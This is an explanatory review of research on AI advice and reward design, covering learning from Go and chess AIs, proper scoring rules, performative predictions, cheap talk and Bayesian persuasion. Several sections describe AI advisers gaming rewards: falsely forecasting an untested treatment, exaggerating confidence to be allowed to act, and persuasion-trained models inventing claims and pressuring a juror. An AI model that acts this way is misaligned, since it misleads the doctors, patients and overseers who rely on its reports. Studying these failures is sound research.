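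The improvement seems to last, at least while players can still train with the tools. *AI Shapes Human Decision Making in Go* (Treacy, 2025) describes a separate analysis of nearly 750,000 moves, which also found that professionals made better decisions when they drew on strategies suggested by an AI program.

It is less clear how general the professionals' new knowledge is. Openings recur from game to game, so a player can memorise the replies the AI recommends. Shin and colleagues found no improvement later in the game, where positions rarely repeat. They suggest that these positions may be too complex, and vary too much between matches, for players to discover new strategies. If so, professionals may have learned many good moves without acquiring the judgment needed to find them.

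### Teaching a concept that had no name

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach something more general in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023; published in the journal PNAS in 2025). They studied AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess by playing against itself, without human examples. They developed a method for finding concepts in AlphaZero that appear to go beyond existing chess knowledge, and chose positions that illustrate each one.

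Four leading grandmasters first tried to solve some of these positions unaided. They then saw what AlphaZero would have played, and all four did better on new positions that illustrated the same concepts.

The grandmasters learned from examples, without a verbal definition of the concepts. Brunnermeier worries that an AI may think in terms that people lack. In this case, people seem to have picked up part of what they were missing once someone had selected the right examples. The selection probably matters a great deal, because a grandmaster looking at AlphaZero's games at random would have no way of knowing which moves belonged together.

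Four people are too few to estimate how well the method works. Some of the improvement may have come from practice with unusual positions, and a group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves would help settle this. The researchers also kept only concepts that another AI could learn from examples, so AlphaZero may have other knowledge that is much harder to teach. And solving a position that someone has chosen for its interest is easier than noticing during a game that the concept applies.

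### Taking the advice away

The studies of Go and chess compare people before and after they had access to an AI. In *Precise or Broad?*, Blaettchen and Sinchaisri instead randomly assigned people to different kinds of advice and then removed it. The advice came from an optimisation routine rather than a trained AI model, so the results are more about how to word advice than about how people respond to AI.

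Participants drove a virtual electric car along a motorway and tried to reach the end as quickly as possible. At each exit, they decided whether to stop and how much to charge. Every stop took 30 minutes of game time plus the time spent charging, and running out of power added 300 minutes. Traffic delays were uncertain, so participants could not be sure how much charge they would need.

Precise advice gave an action, such as leaving at this exit and charging 60%. Broad advice gave a rule for that situation, such as charging enough for this stretch of road and the next one. Both came from the same calculation, but participants who got broad advice had to work out the number themselves.

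Blaettchen and Sinchaisri expected precise advice to work better while it lasted and broad advice to leave people better prepared for a somewhat different task. In their model, the benefit a person carries over to a new task is

(1 − δ)² × α + (1 − δ) × β × e

Here δ measures how different the new task is, from 0 for the same task to 1 for an unrelated one. α is how easy the advice is to use without effort, β is the benefit of each unit of effort, and e is the person's effort while she has the advice. Precise advice has a higher α, while broad advice has a higher β and so gives people more reason to make an effort.

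In the paper's illustrative example, precise advice prepares people better than broad advice only when δ is below 0.125. At δ = 0.5, the carried-over benefit is about 0.13 for precise advice and 0.17 for broad advice. Both benefits approach zero as the tasks become unrelated. The experiments matter because this crossover depends on the assumption that ready-made answers lose their value faster than understanding does.

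In the first experiment, 90 people played two rounds alone, then three with advice, then two without it. The researchers scored each round from 0 for the worst possible time to 1 for the best. In the last round with advice, when traffic was hard to predict, people with precise advice averaged 0.95 and those with broad advice 0.65. On the same map without advice, the precise group was still ahead. On a longer map, the broad group did slightly better, but the difference could easily have been chance.

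Blaettchen and Sinchaisri also report that 76% of the people who played nearly optimally with broad advice continued to do so without it, compared with 55% for precise advice. But this comparison is biased towards broad advice. Almost anyone can play well with precise advice by copying the number it gives, so the people who played well with broad advice were probably better at the game to begin with.

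The second experiment, with 400 people, gave clearer results. It also added a short explanation for some participants, for example that charging for two stretches at once saves time because every stop costs 30 minutes. One half of the participants stayed on a familiar map after the advice ended, with different traffic forecasts in the last round. Their average scores without advice were:

| Earlier advice | Without explanations | With explanations |
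|---|---|---|
| Precise | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Broad | 0.89 | 0.85 |

With explanations, people given precise advice therefore learned most of what they had otherwise missed. Explanations did not help people given broad advice, perhaps because they had already worked out the logic. In the speed-dating experiments, by contrast, explanations barely affected accuracy. One likely reason is that the explanations here described how the task works, while the speed-dating bar charts showed what the model had used.

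The average loss for precise advice seems to come mostly from a minority of participants. In the first round after the advice ended, the median participant in the group without explanations still scored 97% of what they had scored in the last round with it. Participants lost 300 minutes each time they ran out of power, so a few people who did could lower the average a lot.

The other half of the participants moved to a longer map they had never seen, where the kind of advice made no difference and all groups averaged 0.86. Broad advice thus helped only when the new task was fairly close to the old one. The experiment combined two sequences of maps, three kinds of advice, and explanations either shown or hidden, so each group had only about 33 people and the size of the benefit is uncertain.

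Everyone in the experiment received some kind of advice, so the results show which kind people learned more from, but not whether anyone learned more than they would have from practice alone.

In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues gave high school students GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary chat version did 48% better in practice than students without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without AI. A second version gave teacher-designed hints but not the answers. Students who used it did even better in practice, and in the exam they did about as well as those who had never had AI. GPT-4 is now an old model, but students would still be tempted to copy answers from a better one.

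### Which kind of transfer each study measured

The studies can seem to conflict because they measured different things. In the table, "lasting learning" refers to results from tests that people took without the AI's help.

| Study | Change of belief | Change of decision | Better decision | Lasting learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahn and colleagues, speed dating | Yes | No, only estimates | Accuracy of estimates | No |
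| Agarwal and colleagues, radiology | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dreyfuss and Hoong, loans | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shin and colleagues, Go | No | Yes | Yes, as graded by an AI | Yes, over years |
| Schut and colleagues, chess | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, on new positions |
| Blaettchen and Sinchaisri, driving game | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, within one session |

We therefore can't infer from the loan specialists' better decisions or the radiologists' lack of improvement whether either group learned anything. Only the Go study followed people for years, and it didn't randomly assign players to train with or without an AI.

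## Rewarding the AI for accurate predictions or for good outcomes

An AI's advice also depends on how its developers trained it. In one common kind of training, each output gets a numerical reward, and the model changes to make high-reward outputs more likely. Developers who want an AI to help doctors could reward accurate predictions or good results for patients. They could also reward any effect on what the doctor does.

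### A reward for having an effect

Christie and Losey (2023), in *LIMIT*, come close to asking which reward makes an adviser that nobody understands change what a person does. Someone is looking for a lost phone. An interface knows where the phone is but can only switch on lights, and nobody has agreed on what the lights mean. The interface doesn't know what the person is trying to do either. It learns to choose lights that maximise the mutual information between what it knows, θ, and the person's action, a, in a given situation, s:

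I(a; θ | s) = H(a | s) − H(a | s, θ)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in which a fair coin toss counts as one bit. The mutual information is high if the person's next step is hard to predict without knowing where the phone is, but easy to predict with that knowledge. If the phone is equally likely to be on the left or the right, the interface gets zero bits when the person ignores the lights, and one bit, the maximum, when the person always walks towards the phone.

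But someone who reads every light backwards, and so always walks away from the phone, also gives the interface one bit. Christie and Losey acknowledge this. Their reward ensures that the person's decisions change depending on what the interface knows, but not that they improve. They leave that to the person, who learns after each search how close she got and can then reverse her reading of the lights. The doctor with the unknown code used biopsies in the same way.

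The simulated people adapted after each search, and the interface usually brought them closer to the phone than other methods did. It also helped 37 people in an online study and 11 in person. One of the other methods in the simulations adjusted its signals based on the person's success, information that LIMIT didn't receive, but still tended to do worse. That method also used a simpler learning method, so its results aren't good evidence against rewarding success.

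### Paying for honest probabilities

A proper scoring rule rewards forecasts so that a forecaster maximises its expected reward by reporting the probability it believes. The rule is strictly proper if every other report gives a lower expected reward. The best-known example is the quadratic score, or Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared difference between the forecast probability of illness and the outcome, which is 1 for "ill" and 0 for "healthy".

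Suppose the AI's evidence supports a 70% chance that the patient is ill. The table compares the quadratic penalty the AI can expect with a penalty equal to the plain distance.

| Reported chance of illness | Expected quadratic penalty | Expected plain-distance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

With the quadratic penalty, the honest report does best. With the plain distance, the AI does best by claiming certainty. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, give the general formula. If the true probability is p and the report is r, the expected quadratic penalty is

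(r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The report affects only the first term, which is zero when r equals p.

Better evidence also lowers the penalty. An AI that gives every patient a 20% chance of being ill, because one in five is, has an average penalty of 0.16. If it also had the results of the earlier system, which flags 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, honest forecasts would lower its average penalty to about 0.075.

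This may not be enough if gathering evidence takes effort. *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* (Li and Libgober, 2023) studies a forecaster in this position, such as an analyst searching a company's accounts for red flags. If the reward favors the likelier outcome too strongly, she does best to stop searching and predict that outcome. The ideal reward therefore changes with her belief. One fixed scoring rule, applied to one final report, can still get the most effort out of her in some cases, for instance if a flag would settle the question or if evidence can only support one outcome. In other cases, the reward may have to depend on both what she reports and when.

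A proper scoring rule also doesn't ensure that anyone can use the forecast. The penalty depends only on the forecast and the outcome. An AI that reports its 70% in a code the doctor can't read earns the same reward as one that reports it in plain figures, as long as the scorer can read the code. The penalty also stays the same if the doctor gives the forecast too little weight, as the radiologists in the experiments did.

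The rule also needs a true outcome for comparison. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, ask whether training can make an AI report honestly on things that people can't observe. They show that correct feedback can reward honest answers in some circumstances. But they prove that no feedback based only on the AI's behaviour is certain to produce an honest AI, even if all the feedback in training is correct. Suppose the feedback comes from biopsies, which are correct in every training case. An AI that reports whether the patient is ill then earns the same rewards as one that reports what the biopsy will show. Their reports differ only later, when a patient has a disease that biopsies miss.

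### The most accurate model may not be the most useful

Doctors rarely act on a prediction alone. They may order another test or ask a colleague. In *Training AI for When Humans Will Use It*, Bryan and Gans (2026) argue that an AI's value depends on what people combine it with, so training it for the greatest overall accuracy is generally not best.

For example, suppose 20 of 100 patients are ill. The doctor can choose between two models, and she can check any patient the model flags with a biopsy that is always right.

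| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients missed | 6 | 1 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 2 | 15 |
| Accuracy | 92% | 84% |
| Mistakes if she treats everyone flagged | 8 | 16 |
| Mistakes if she biopsies everyone flagged | 6 | 1 |
| Biopsies needed | 16 | 34 |

A is better if no biopsies are done. If patients flagged by the AI get a biopsy, B's false alarms do little harm because the biopsy catches them all, but the patients A misses still go undetected. If a biopsy is a tenth as bad as a mistake, the total harm is 7.6 with A and 4.4 with B.

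The best choice can also change suddenly. If a biopsy is 0.20 times as bad as a mistake, the doctor should use B and biopsy everyone flagged. At 0.21, she should use A and skip the biopsies. A sudden change is unavoidable with only two models, but Bryan and Gans explain why the best way to train a model can also change suddenly.

This argument is about AI that makes coarse predictions. If A and B are two cut-offs on the same risk score, the AI could instead report the score and let the doctor choose the cut-off. But she would need to know how to choose it, and the loan specialists did better with a well-chosen yes or no than with the full score.

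Even a model that reports full probabilities learns imperfectly. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) therefore treats the choice of training penalty as an incentive problem, in which a person sets the penalty for the model and then uses its predictions to decide what to do. An honest forecaster with perfect knowledge would do best under any proper scoring rule, but an imperfect one will make errors, and rules differ in the range of probabilities where they penalize errors most. A doctor who treats patients whose risk is above 50% is badly served by a model that can tell a 1% risk from a 3% risk but is vague around 50%.

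How much the doctor checks may also depend on the AI. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) presents a model in which advice can do either, and making it easier to interpret can lead to worse decisions. Suppose half of all patients are ill, and the doctor considers the time and effort of a biopsy as bad as 0.3 of a mistake. Without an AI, she biopsies everyone and makes no mistakes. Then she gets an AI that is right 80% of the time. Following it leads to an average of 0.2 mistakes per patient, which she considers better than doing a biopsy, so she stops doing biopsies and treats 20 patients in 100 wrongly. By her own reckoning she is better off, because the effort she saves outweighs the mistakes, but the patients are worse off. If the advice had been too hard to interpret, she would have ignored it and kept doing biopsies.

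One response is to train the AI on the result that it and the person reach together, and to let it withhold advice. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) describes an adviser that estimates how likely the person is to accept a recommendation that contradicts her. It then compares the loss if she accepts with the loss if she doesn't, and can stay silent. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) tested a similar idea in a large experiment. Selective advice, given only when it was likely to help, improved people's decisions more than constant advice did, and Noti and Chen report that it also helped people learn.

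### When only one forecast is put to the test

So far the doctor's choice of treatment has not affected which predictions she could check. Now suppose she asks the AI how likely a patient is to recover with each of two treatments, X and Y, and always gives the one with the higher figure. The AI's evidence supports 5% for X and 60% for Y. The quadratic score applies only to the prediction for the treatment she gives, because nobody sees what the other would have done.

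If the AI reports both figures honestly, she gives Y, and the AI's expected penalty is 0.24. If it reports 5% for X and 0% for Y, she gives X, and the expected penalty falls to 0.0475, because a treatment that nearly always fails is easier to predict. The AI receives no penalty for the false claim about Y, because she never gives Y and so never tests the claim.

In 2010 Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that this problem is general. If a person always takes the action with the best forecast, no scoring rule can make honesty about every action the forecaster's single best strategy. Yiling Chen and Ian Kash extended their analysis in 2011 to other ways of choosing an action, including random ones.

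Developers could instead reward the AI only for recoveries. It would then do best by getting the doctor to give Y, but its figures would no longer have to be accurate. Reporting "Y 2%, X 1%" would get the same reward as reporting its honest estimates, because either would lead the doctor to give Y.

Combining the two rewards does better. Suppose the AI earns one point if the patient recovers, minus the quadratic penalty for its forecast of the treatment given. With an honest forecast p, its expected reward is

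p − p(1 − p) = p²

This comes to 0.36 for Y and 0.0025 for X, so the AI does best by recommending Y and giving its true chance of success. But it can still report anything below 60% for X. Lovén and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer that when the forecasts drive the decision, one can truthfully elicit only the expected value of the recommended action. This may not matter to a doctor who always follows the advice, but a doctor whose patient turns out to be allergic to Y needs to know whether X works in 5% of cases or in 50%.

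The combination also fails if the doctor acts only above some fixed level of confidence. Lovén and colleagues study an AI that loses points for inaccurate confidence under a quadratic score but gains a reward whenever a person lets it act. Suppose the doctor lets the AI act when it reports 80% or above, and the AI gets 0.05 for acting. If the true chance of success is 70%, reporting 80% adds only 0.01 to the penalty, so the AI gains by exaggerating. It gains in the same way whenever the true chance is between about 58% and 80%, so it reports 80% in all these cases and the doctor can't tell them apart.

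Lovén and colleagues also report an experiment with 540 configurations that confirmed their predictions, and they repeated it with two more families of models. They used such a reward to pick the best of several answers rather than to train a model, so the experiment is weaker evidence about what training would produce. One of their two remedies is to separate the roles, so that whatever reports the confidence gains nothing from the approval.

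### Sometimes choosing at random

The doctor can make every forecast count by giving each treatment some chance of being chosen. Suppose she randomly gives 90% of patients the treatment with the higher forecast and 10% the other. She then divides each of the AI's penalties by the probability of choosing the treatment she gave, so the penalty is multiplied by ten when she gives the treatment with the lower forecast. On average, each forecast then counts as much as if she had tested it every time.

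The AI no longer gains by making Y look worse than it is. Its expected penalty, summed over the two treatments, is about 0.29 if it reports honestly. This rises to about 0.65 if it reports 0% for Y, whichever treatment she gives more often. Lovén and colleagues summarise later work by Chen and others as showing that honest reporting is again the AI's best strategy exactly when the person commits to giving every action some chance of being chosen and corrects the scores in this way.

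Ten in every 100 patients then get a treatment that works for 5% of patients instead of one that works for 60%, so about five or six fewer recover. If she used X for only 1% of patients, about one fewer patient in 200 would recover, but she would have to multiply the rare penalties by 100. The AI's reward would then vary widely, and training would need many more cases.

For some decisions, choosing at random even 1% of the time is too much. Clinical trials assign treatments at random, but normally only when doctors don't know which is better. Nobody should give a patient a drug that is probably fatal in order to keep an adviser honest, and threatening to do so works only if the person making the decision would carry out the threat.

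*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) adds that people who choose their own decision rule have a reason to avoid this remedy. In its model, the rule that is best for the person relying on the forecasts makes honest forecasting no longer optimal for the forecaster. The doctor would like the AI to expect random choices, but would then like to give the better treatment every time.

### Predictions that change what they predict

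A forecast can also affect the event it predicts. Suppose doctors treat a patient intensively if the AI puts the risk of death at 30%, and 30% of such patients die. If it puts the risk at 95%, they withdraw treatment, and 95% die. Either forecast would be accurate. The average quadratic penalty is 0.21 for the 30% forecast and 0.0475 for the 95% one, so an AI rewarded for accuracy would score better by forecasting 95%, even though more patients would die.

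The AI may even do best with a forecast that is wrong. Suppose the chance of a run on a bank is 20% plus half of whatever the AI publicly forecasts. The only accurate forecast is 40%, with an expected penalty of 0.24. If the AI forecasts 0%, the chance of a run falls to 20% and the expected penalty falls to 0.20. The false forecast has a lower penalty because it makes the outcome more predictable, and in this case it also does some good by making a run less likely.

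*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld et al., 2023) shows that when a forecast can influence the outcome, the forecast with the best expected score generally doesn't match what the forecaster believes will happen once the forecast is out. If there are only two possible outcomes and the forecast's influence on them is limited, a suitable scoring rule can bring the forecast with the best expected score as close as desired to an accurate one. This is impossible with more than two outcomes.

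Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes making AIs compete instead. Suppose the doctor asks two AIs about X and Y, and each earns its own score minus the other's. Both know the true figures, 5% and 60%. If one reports 0% for Y and the other is honest, the doctor still sees a 60% forecast and gives Y, and the dishonest AI scores 0.36 less than its rival. If she gave X instead, both would have forecast 5% and neither would gain, because steering her towards a predictable treatment helps the rival just as much.

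This depends on the two AIs having the same information. If one correctly estimated that X works in 5% of cases and the other estimated 30%, the better-informed AI would gain whenever she gave X, so it would have an incentive to persuade her to give it.

Another method is to score the AI only on a few randomly chosen forecasts that nobody reads. An unread forecast can't influence anything, so the AI scores best by forecasting honestly. But its forecasts are then for the case where nobody reads them, and may be wrong once people do. In the bank example, the chance of a run is 20% if nobody hears the forecast, so the AI would correctly say 20%, but publishing that figure would raise the chance to 30%.

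### Understood, or only obeyed

An AI rewarded for patients' recoveries benefits from being understood only if that changes what the doctor does. If she always follows its recommendations, it gets the same reward for "give Y" with or without a full explanation. Explaining can increase its reward when she knows something the AI doesn't. For example, if the explanation shows her that the recommendation ignores her patient's allergy, she can overrule it, and the patient does better.

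Explanation can also lead to a better outcome if she would otherwise reject good advice, but so can anything else that persuades her. For example, the doctor starts with a probability of 20%, treats at 50% or above, and moves 40% of the way towards whatever the AI reports. The AI has considered everything she knows and more, and the right figure is 60%. If it reports 60%, she ends up at 36% and doesn't treat. If it reports 95%, she ends up at 50% and does.

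Rewarding the AI for accuracy therefore encourages it to give the honest figure, even though that leads her to the wrong decision. Rewarding it for outcomes encourages it to exaggerate so that she makes the right one. I don't think either is clearly better for her. The exaggeration helps her with this patient, but a "95%" that comes true 60% of the time will mislead anyone who later takes it at face value.

 

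Rewarding the AI for the accuracy of the doctor's final estimate wouldn't remove the problem. If the AI reported 100%, her estimate would be 52%, which is closer to 60% than it would be after the honest report.

An AI that fully shares the doctor's goal may still do best by hiding something from her. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) proves that an ideal assistant must sometimes interfere with what a person can observe, even if she responds optimally. This seems to conflict with the principle that free information never hurts. One reason interference can help is that it can communicate something. If an AI can't comment on lab results but can blank them out, it can blank a faulty result to tell the doctor not to rely on it. She benefits only if she knows what the blank means, so here the reward does depend on her understanding the AI.

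Outcome rewards also need someone to judge the outcome, and the advice may affect the judgment. A doctor who has read that the patient will recover may see recovery in an ambiguous scan. Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, argues that advice should influence the decision but not the verdict that determines the adviser's pay. He proves that faithful advice remains the best policy if

γ > D + 2Lε

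γ is how much more an adviser would earn from faithful advice than from any other advice if the advice did not affect the verdict. D is what the adviser could gain from the decision itself, L is how strongly the payment depends on the verdict, and ε is how far the advice can shift the verdict's probabilities. With D at 0.1, L at 1 and ε at 0.05, γ must exceed 0.2. Making all the payments ten times as large makes D matter less, so γ, measured on the original scale, need only exceed 0.11. But no increase in payments lowers this threshold below 0.10, because larger payments also make it more profitable to influence the verdict.

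Some proposals reward the information itself. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) looks for a reward that would lead an AI to give the most useful information it has, as judged by a fully informed person. Other information can be used to challenge what the AI offers, so a true and useful point may stay hidden if a misleading objection to it is cheap and the answer to that objection is expensive. The paper therefore aims for a weaker guarantee, that the information given falls short of the best by no more than the cost of defending it.

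*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) comes closest to rewarding understanding. It describes an AI designed to produce "enlightening" messages, meaning ones that help people do better on prediction tasks. How much people learn from these messages depends on the tasks. The doctor can copy the AI's figure if she is predicting the outcome for the patient it has just described. But if she has to predict outcomes for new patients without its help, the AI gets little reward for a bare recommendation and more for showing her which pattern in the blood results to look for.

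## Rewarding the AI for approval, and advisers with aims of their own

In the last section's final example, an AI reported 95% instead of 60% because a cautious doctor would otherwise have rejected good advice. This exaggeration was meant to help the patient, but an adviser may also exaggerate to serve its own aims. A diagnostic system may come from a company that sells the treatment, or its training may have rewarded it for being believed. Economists have long studied what a listener can learn from an adviser who knows more than she does and wants something different.

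### An adviser with a known bias

In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed cheap talk, in which an adviser sends messages that don't directly affect the adviser's own payoff and isn't bound to any rule for choosing them. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard version of the model and uses it to test language models.

In a medical example, a doctor must choose a dose between 0 and 1. The right dose for her patient is equally likely to be anywhere in that range. The AI knows the right dose but aims for one that is 0.12 higher, and the doctor knows about this bias. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the dose the patient gets and the dose that side aims for.

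Exact reports can't work here, because however much the doctor subtracts from the AI's report, the AI gains by adding a little more. If the right dose is 0.50 and she believes whatever she reads, the AI does best to report 0.62. If she learns to subtract 0.12, it does best to report 0.74.

A vaguer message can work, because the only exaggeration it allows is too large even for the AI's own purposes. Suppose the AI reports only "low", for right doses below 0.26, or "high", for the rest. The doctor responds with the middle of the reported range, which is 0.13 or 0.63. If the right dose is 0.20, the AI is aiming for 0.32, which is closer to 0.13 than to 0.63, so it has no reason to exaggerate. If the right dose is exactly 0.26, the AI is aiming for 0.38, which is halfway between the two, so both messages serve its aim equally well.

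With a smaller bias, more messages can survive. Each range has to be longer than the one below it by four times the bias, b, and all of them have to fit between 0 and 1. This is possible with N messages only if

2b × N × (N − 1) < 1

| Bias | Most messages possible | Boundaries between them | Doctor's average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | None needed | 0 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 | 0.013 |
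| 0.08 | 3 | 0.01, 0.35 | 0.026 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.035 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | None | 0.083 |

With a bias of 0.25 or more, the AI can only send the same message whatever the right dose is, so the doctor learns nothing. The table shows the most the doctor can learn. For any bias, the AI and the doctor can also settle into a pattern with fewer messages, or one in which the messages mean nothing and the doctor ignores them.

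The AI loses from this too. With a bias of 0.12, its average loss is 0.050, compared with 0.014 if the doctor always knew the right dose. It would therefore benefit from promising to tell the truth if the doctor believed it, but she has no reason to.

### How language models behaved as biased advisers

Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave this game to eight language models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and collected 39,569 messages. Each model received the state, its own bias and the payoff rule, and sent one message. The listener was a statistical program that had learned from other messages what each kind of message implied.

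The models still gave precise figures, usually the true figure plus their bias. With a bias of 0.12, for example, they would report 0.62 when the truth was 0.50. On a scale where 1 means that the listener can recover the state completely and 0 means that the listener learns nothing, their messages scored 0.96 at a bias of 0.01 and 0.82 at a bias of 0.12. The most informative pattern the theory allows would have scored 0.53 and 0.18. (These averages leave out Llama-3.3-70B, which often broke the format.) Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. People in laboratory versions of the game also tend to reveal more than the theory predicts.

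This is weaker evidence of honesty than it may seem. The program had a record of past messages, so it could subtract the bias and recover the truth from an exaggerated message. A doctor with no such record might take 0.62 at face value and give the dose the AI was aiming for.

Vagueness would also have left the models worse off with this listener. When the researchers told them how many ranges the theory allows, the four newer reasoning models gave a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages, and the four others almost never did. But the hint increased the sender's loss in 29 of 32 comparisons. The models may therefore have been capable of strategic vagueness but had no reason to use it. Hasani Balyani and colleagues note that the experiment can't show what the models would do if vagueness benefited them.

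The listening program also misinterpreted messages. With a bias of 0.01 and the hint, GPT-5.5 gave the exact ranges in 80% of its messages, but the first version of the program scored those messages at only 0.17 because it put the 7 in "Interval 7" on the same scale as a dose of 0.51. A version that distinguished the formats scored the same messages at 0.54.

### The prosecutor and the judge

Cheap talk fails because the adviser can't commit to a rule for what it will reveal. In Bayesian persuasion, which Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow studied in 2011, the adviser commits to such a rule in advance and chooses it to steer the listener's decision.

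Their example is a prosecutor who wants convictions. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. The judge wants to be right and convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. Without further evidence, she acquits everyone and is right in 70 of the 100 cases.

The prosecutor chooses what kind of investigation to run and must report the result honestly. He picks one that points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. When the result points to guilt, the judge knows the defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, so she convicts. When it doesn't, she knows he is innocent.

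She now convicts 60 defendants, 30 of them correctly, and correctly acquits the other 40. She is right 70 times in 100, as before, even though her belief changes in every case and her decision changes in 60. An investigation that separated the guilty from the innocent would have made her right every time.

This is consistent with Blackwell's result that a free message never makes an ideal user's decisions worse. The prosecutor adds innocent defendants until adding any more would make the judge ignore him, and at that point his message does not improve her decisions.

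The doctor can be in the same position even if she knows exactly how reliable her system is. If 20 in 100 patients are ill and she treats anyone with at least a 50% chance of being ill, a company that sells the treatment would want a system that flags all 20 ill patients and 20 of the 80 healthy ones. The company could publish both error rates truthfully. She would treat the 40 flagged patients and be right about 80 of the 100, the same number as if she had treated nobody.

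The judge would do better if she could bind herself too. If she committed to convicting only when guilt is at least 80% likely, the prosecutor could get an average of at most 7.5 innocent defendants convicted per 100 tried, and she would be right 92.5% of the time. But she would have to acquit a defendant who was 79% likely to be guilty, although by her own standard she should convict him.

The result also depends on the prosecutor's reward jumping when the judge's belief in guilt reaches 50%. If his reward were instead the square of the probability the judge gives to guilt, he would do best to reveal everything. That would earn him 0.30 on average, compared with 0.15 for the rule above and 0.09 for revealing nothing. If his reward were the square root of that probability, he would do best to reveal nothing.

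Developers choose an AI's reward, so they could in principle pick one that favours full disclosure. But in the model, the adviser always reports its findings truthfully. If an AI could misreport its findings, developers would also need a safeguard such as the proper scoring rules from the last section, which work only if someone eventually learns the outcome.

### How much a listener can gain

The judge gained nothing, but she had only one question to answer. In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) ask how much a listener can gain when she has n yes-or-no questions and wants to get as many right as possible. A single adviser knows all the answers and wants her to answer "yes" as often as possible, whatever the truth. The adviser commits to a rule for what to reveal. The listener knows this rule and the probability of every combination of answers, and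 she updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule.

Let R₀ be the number she would expect to get right without advice. If the adviser uses a rule that is best for itself, she can expect to get at most

(n + R₀) / 2

right with it. In other words, the advice can remove at most half of her mistakes. If she would get 7 out of 10 right on her own, she can't expect more than 8.5. Someone who guesses always gets at least half right on average, so advice can never improve her score by more than 50%.

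The proof uses the fact that whenever the true answer is "no", either she correctly answers "no" or she answers "yes", as the adviser wants. The adviser can always get a "yes" in many of these cases by using a decoy. It shows her two complete sets of answers, the true one and one drawn at random, without revealing which is which. Both are equally likely to be true, so she may as well answer "yes" wherever either set has a "yes". This alone preserves at least half of her mistakes, and the adviser's best rule does at least as well for the adviser.

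If the questions are independent, she gains nothing, because the adviser can treat each one as the prosecutor treated each defendant and bring her to the point of indifference between "yes" and "no" every time. If the answers are related, a message about one question also affects her beliefs about the others, so the adviser may be unable to do this for all of them at once. She can gain at most as many correct answers as the adviser loses in "yes" answers this way. Yachbes and Tardos found a case with six related questions in which advice improves her score by about 26%, so the largest possible improvement is between 26% and 50%.

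These are upper limits, and she may gain much less. They also assume that she knows the adviser's rule. Someone who is wrong about the rule can end up worse off than with no advice, like the doctor in the first section who underestimated how often her system gave false alarms.

### When the adviser's aim is unknown

The listener in these models knows what the adviser wants. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) instead consider a person who doesn't know whether an AI shares her aims or has exactly opposite ones.

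In their example, a risky treatment works for 40% of patients. A patient who benefits counts as +1 and a patient treated needlessly as −1, so without more information, treating nobody is best. The AI can see an attribute that 40% of patients have. Suppose the patients who have it are exactly those who benefit. An AI that shares the person's aims reports this, and treating only those patients yields a gain of 40 for every 100 patients.

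A hostile AI instead reports that the treatment works for two thirds of the 60% and for none of the others. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, so the claim is consistent with everything the person knows. She then treats 60 patients, none of whom benefit, for a loss of 60.

Checking the AI's claims against existing data therefore isn't enough. Fudenberg and Liang propose limiting what the AI can see. Suppose 25% of patients need treatment, and the AI sees only an attribute that 1% of patients have. It can persuade the person to treat that 1% but not the other 99%, because at most about a quarter of the others could need treatment. The AI can then change the treatment of only 1% of patients, which limits the harm a hostile AI can do but also the help a friendly one can give.

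The protection is weaker when about half of all patients need treatment, because either group could then plausibly need it. The model also leaves out later evidence. If the doctor could see how the first few treated patients did, she would soon discover the lie.

### Training a model to persuade

The advisers in these models start with fixed aims, but an AI's behaviour depends on its training. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, examined what happens when that training rewards persuasion. They used records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. One language model played the prosecutor and had to argue from a fixed list of evidence. Another played a juror and, after each of three rounds, stated the probability that it would convict. The prosecutor's reward was almost entirely the change in that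 probability, and didn't depend on whether the defendant was guilty.

The researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. Against a stubborn juror whose probability started at 10%, the untrained models raised it by 49 and 37 percentage points on average. After 100 training steps, both raised it by 86 points, to about 96%. They also made more than six invented claims per trial, up from about one. They misrepresented real evidence more often and put more pressure on the juror, with lines such as "I urge you to update your belief". The behavior carried over to selling houses and giving nutrition advice, which the models had not trained on.

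The prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example couldn't have done this. In 60 of every 100 cases, his judge believes guilt is 50% likely, and in the other 40 she believes it is impossible, so her average belief is still the 30% she started with. If she starts with the right prior and knows how he chooses his reports, he can't change that average. The Old Bailey juror started from an assigned figure, so some movement was probably justified. But the evidence was the same before and after training, and a juror who ends up near 96% in almost every case can't be telling the guilty from the innocent.

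Dishonest tactics and logical arguments were both among the tactics most closely associated with large changes in the juror's belief, and the reward didn't distinguish between them.

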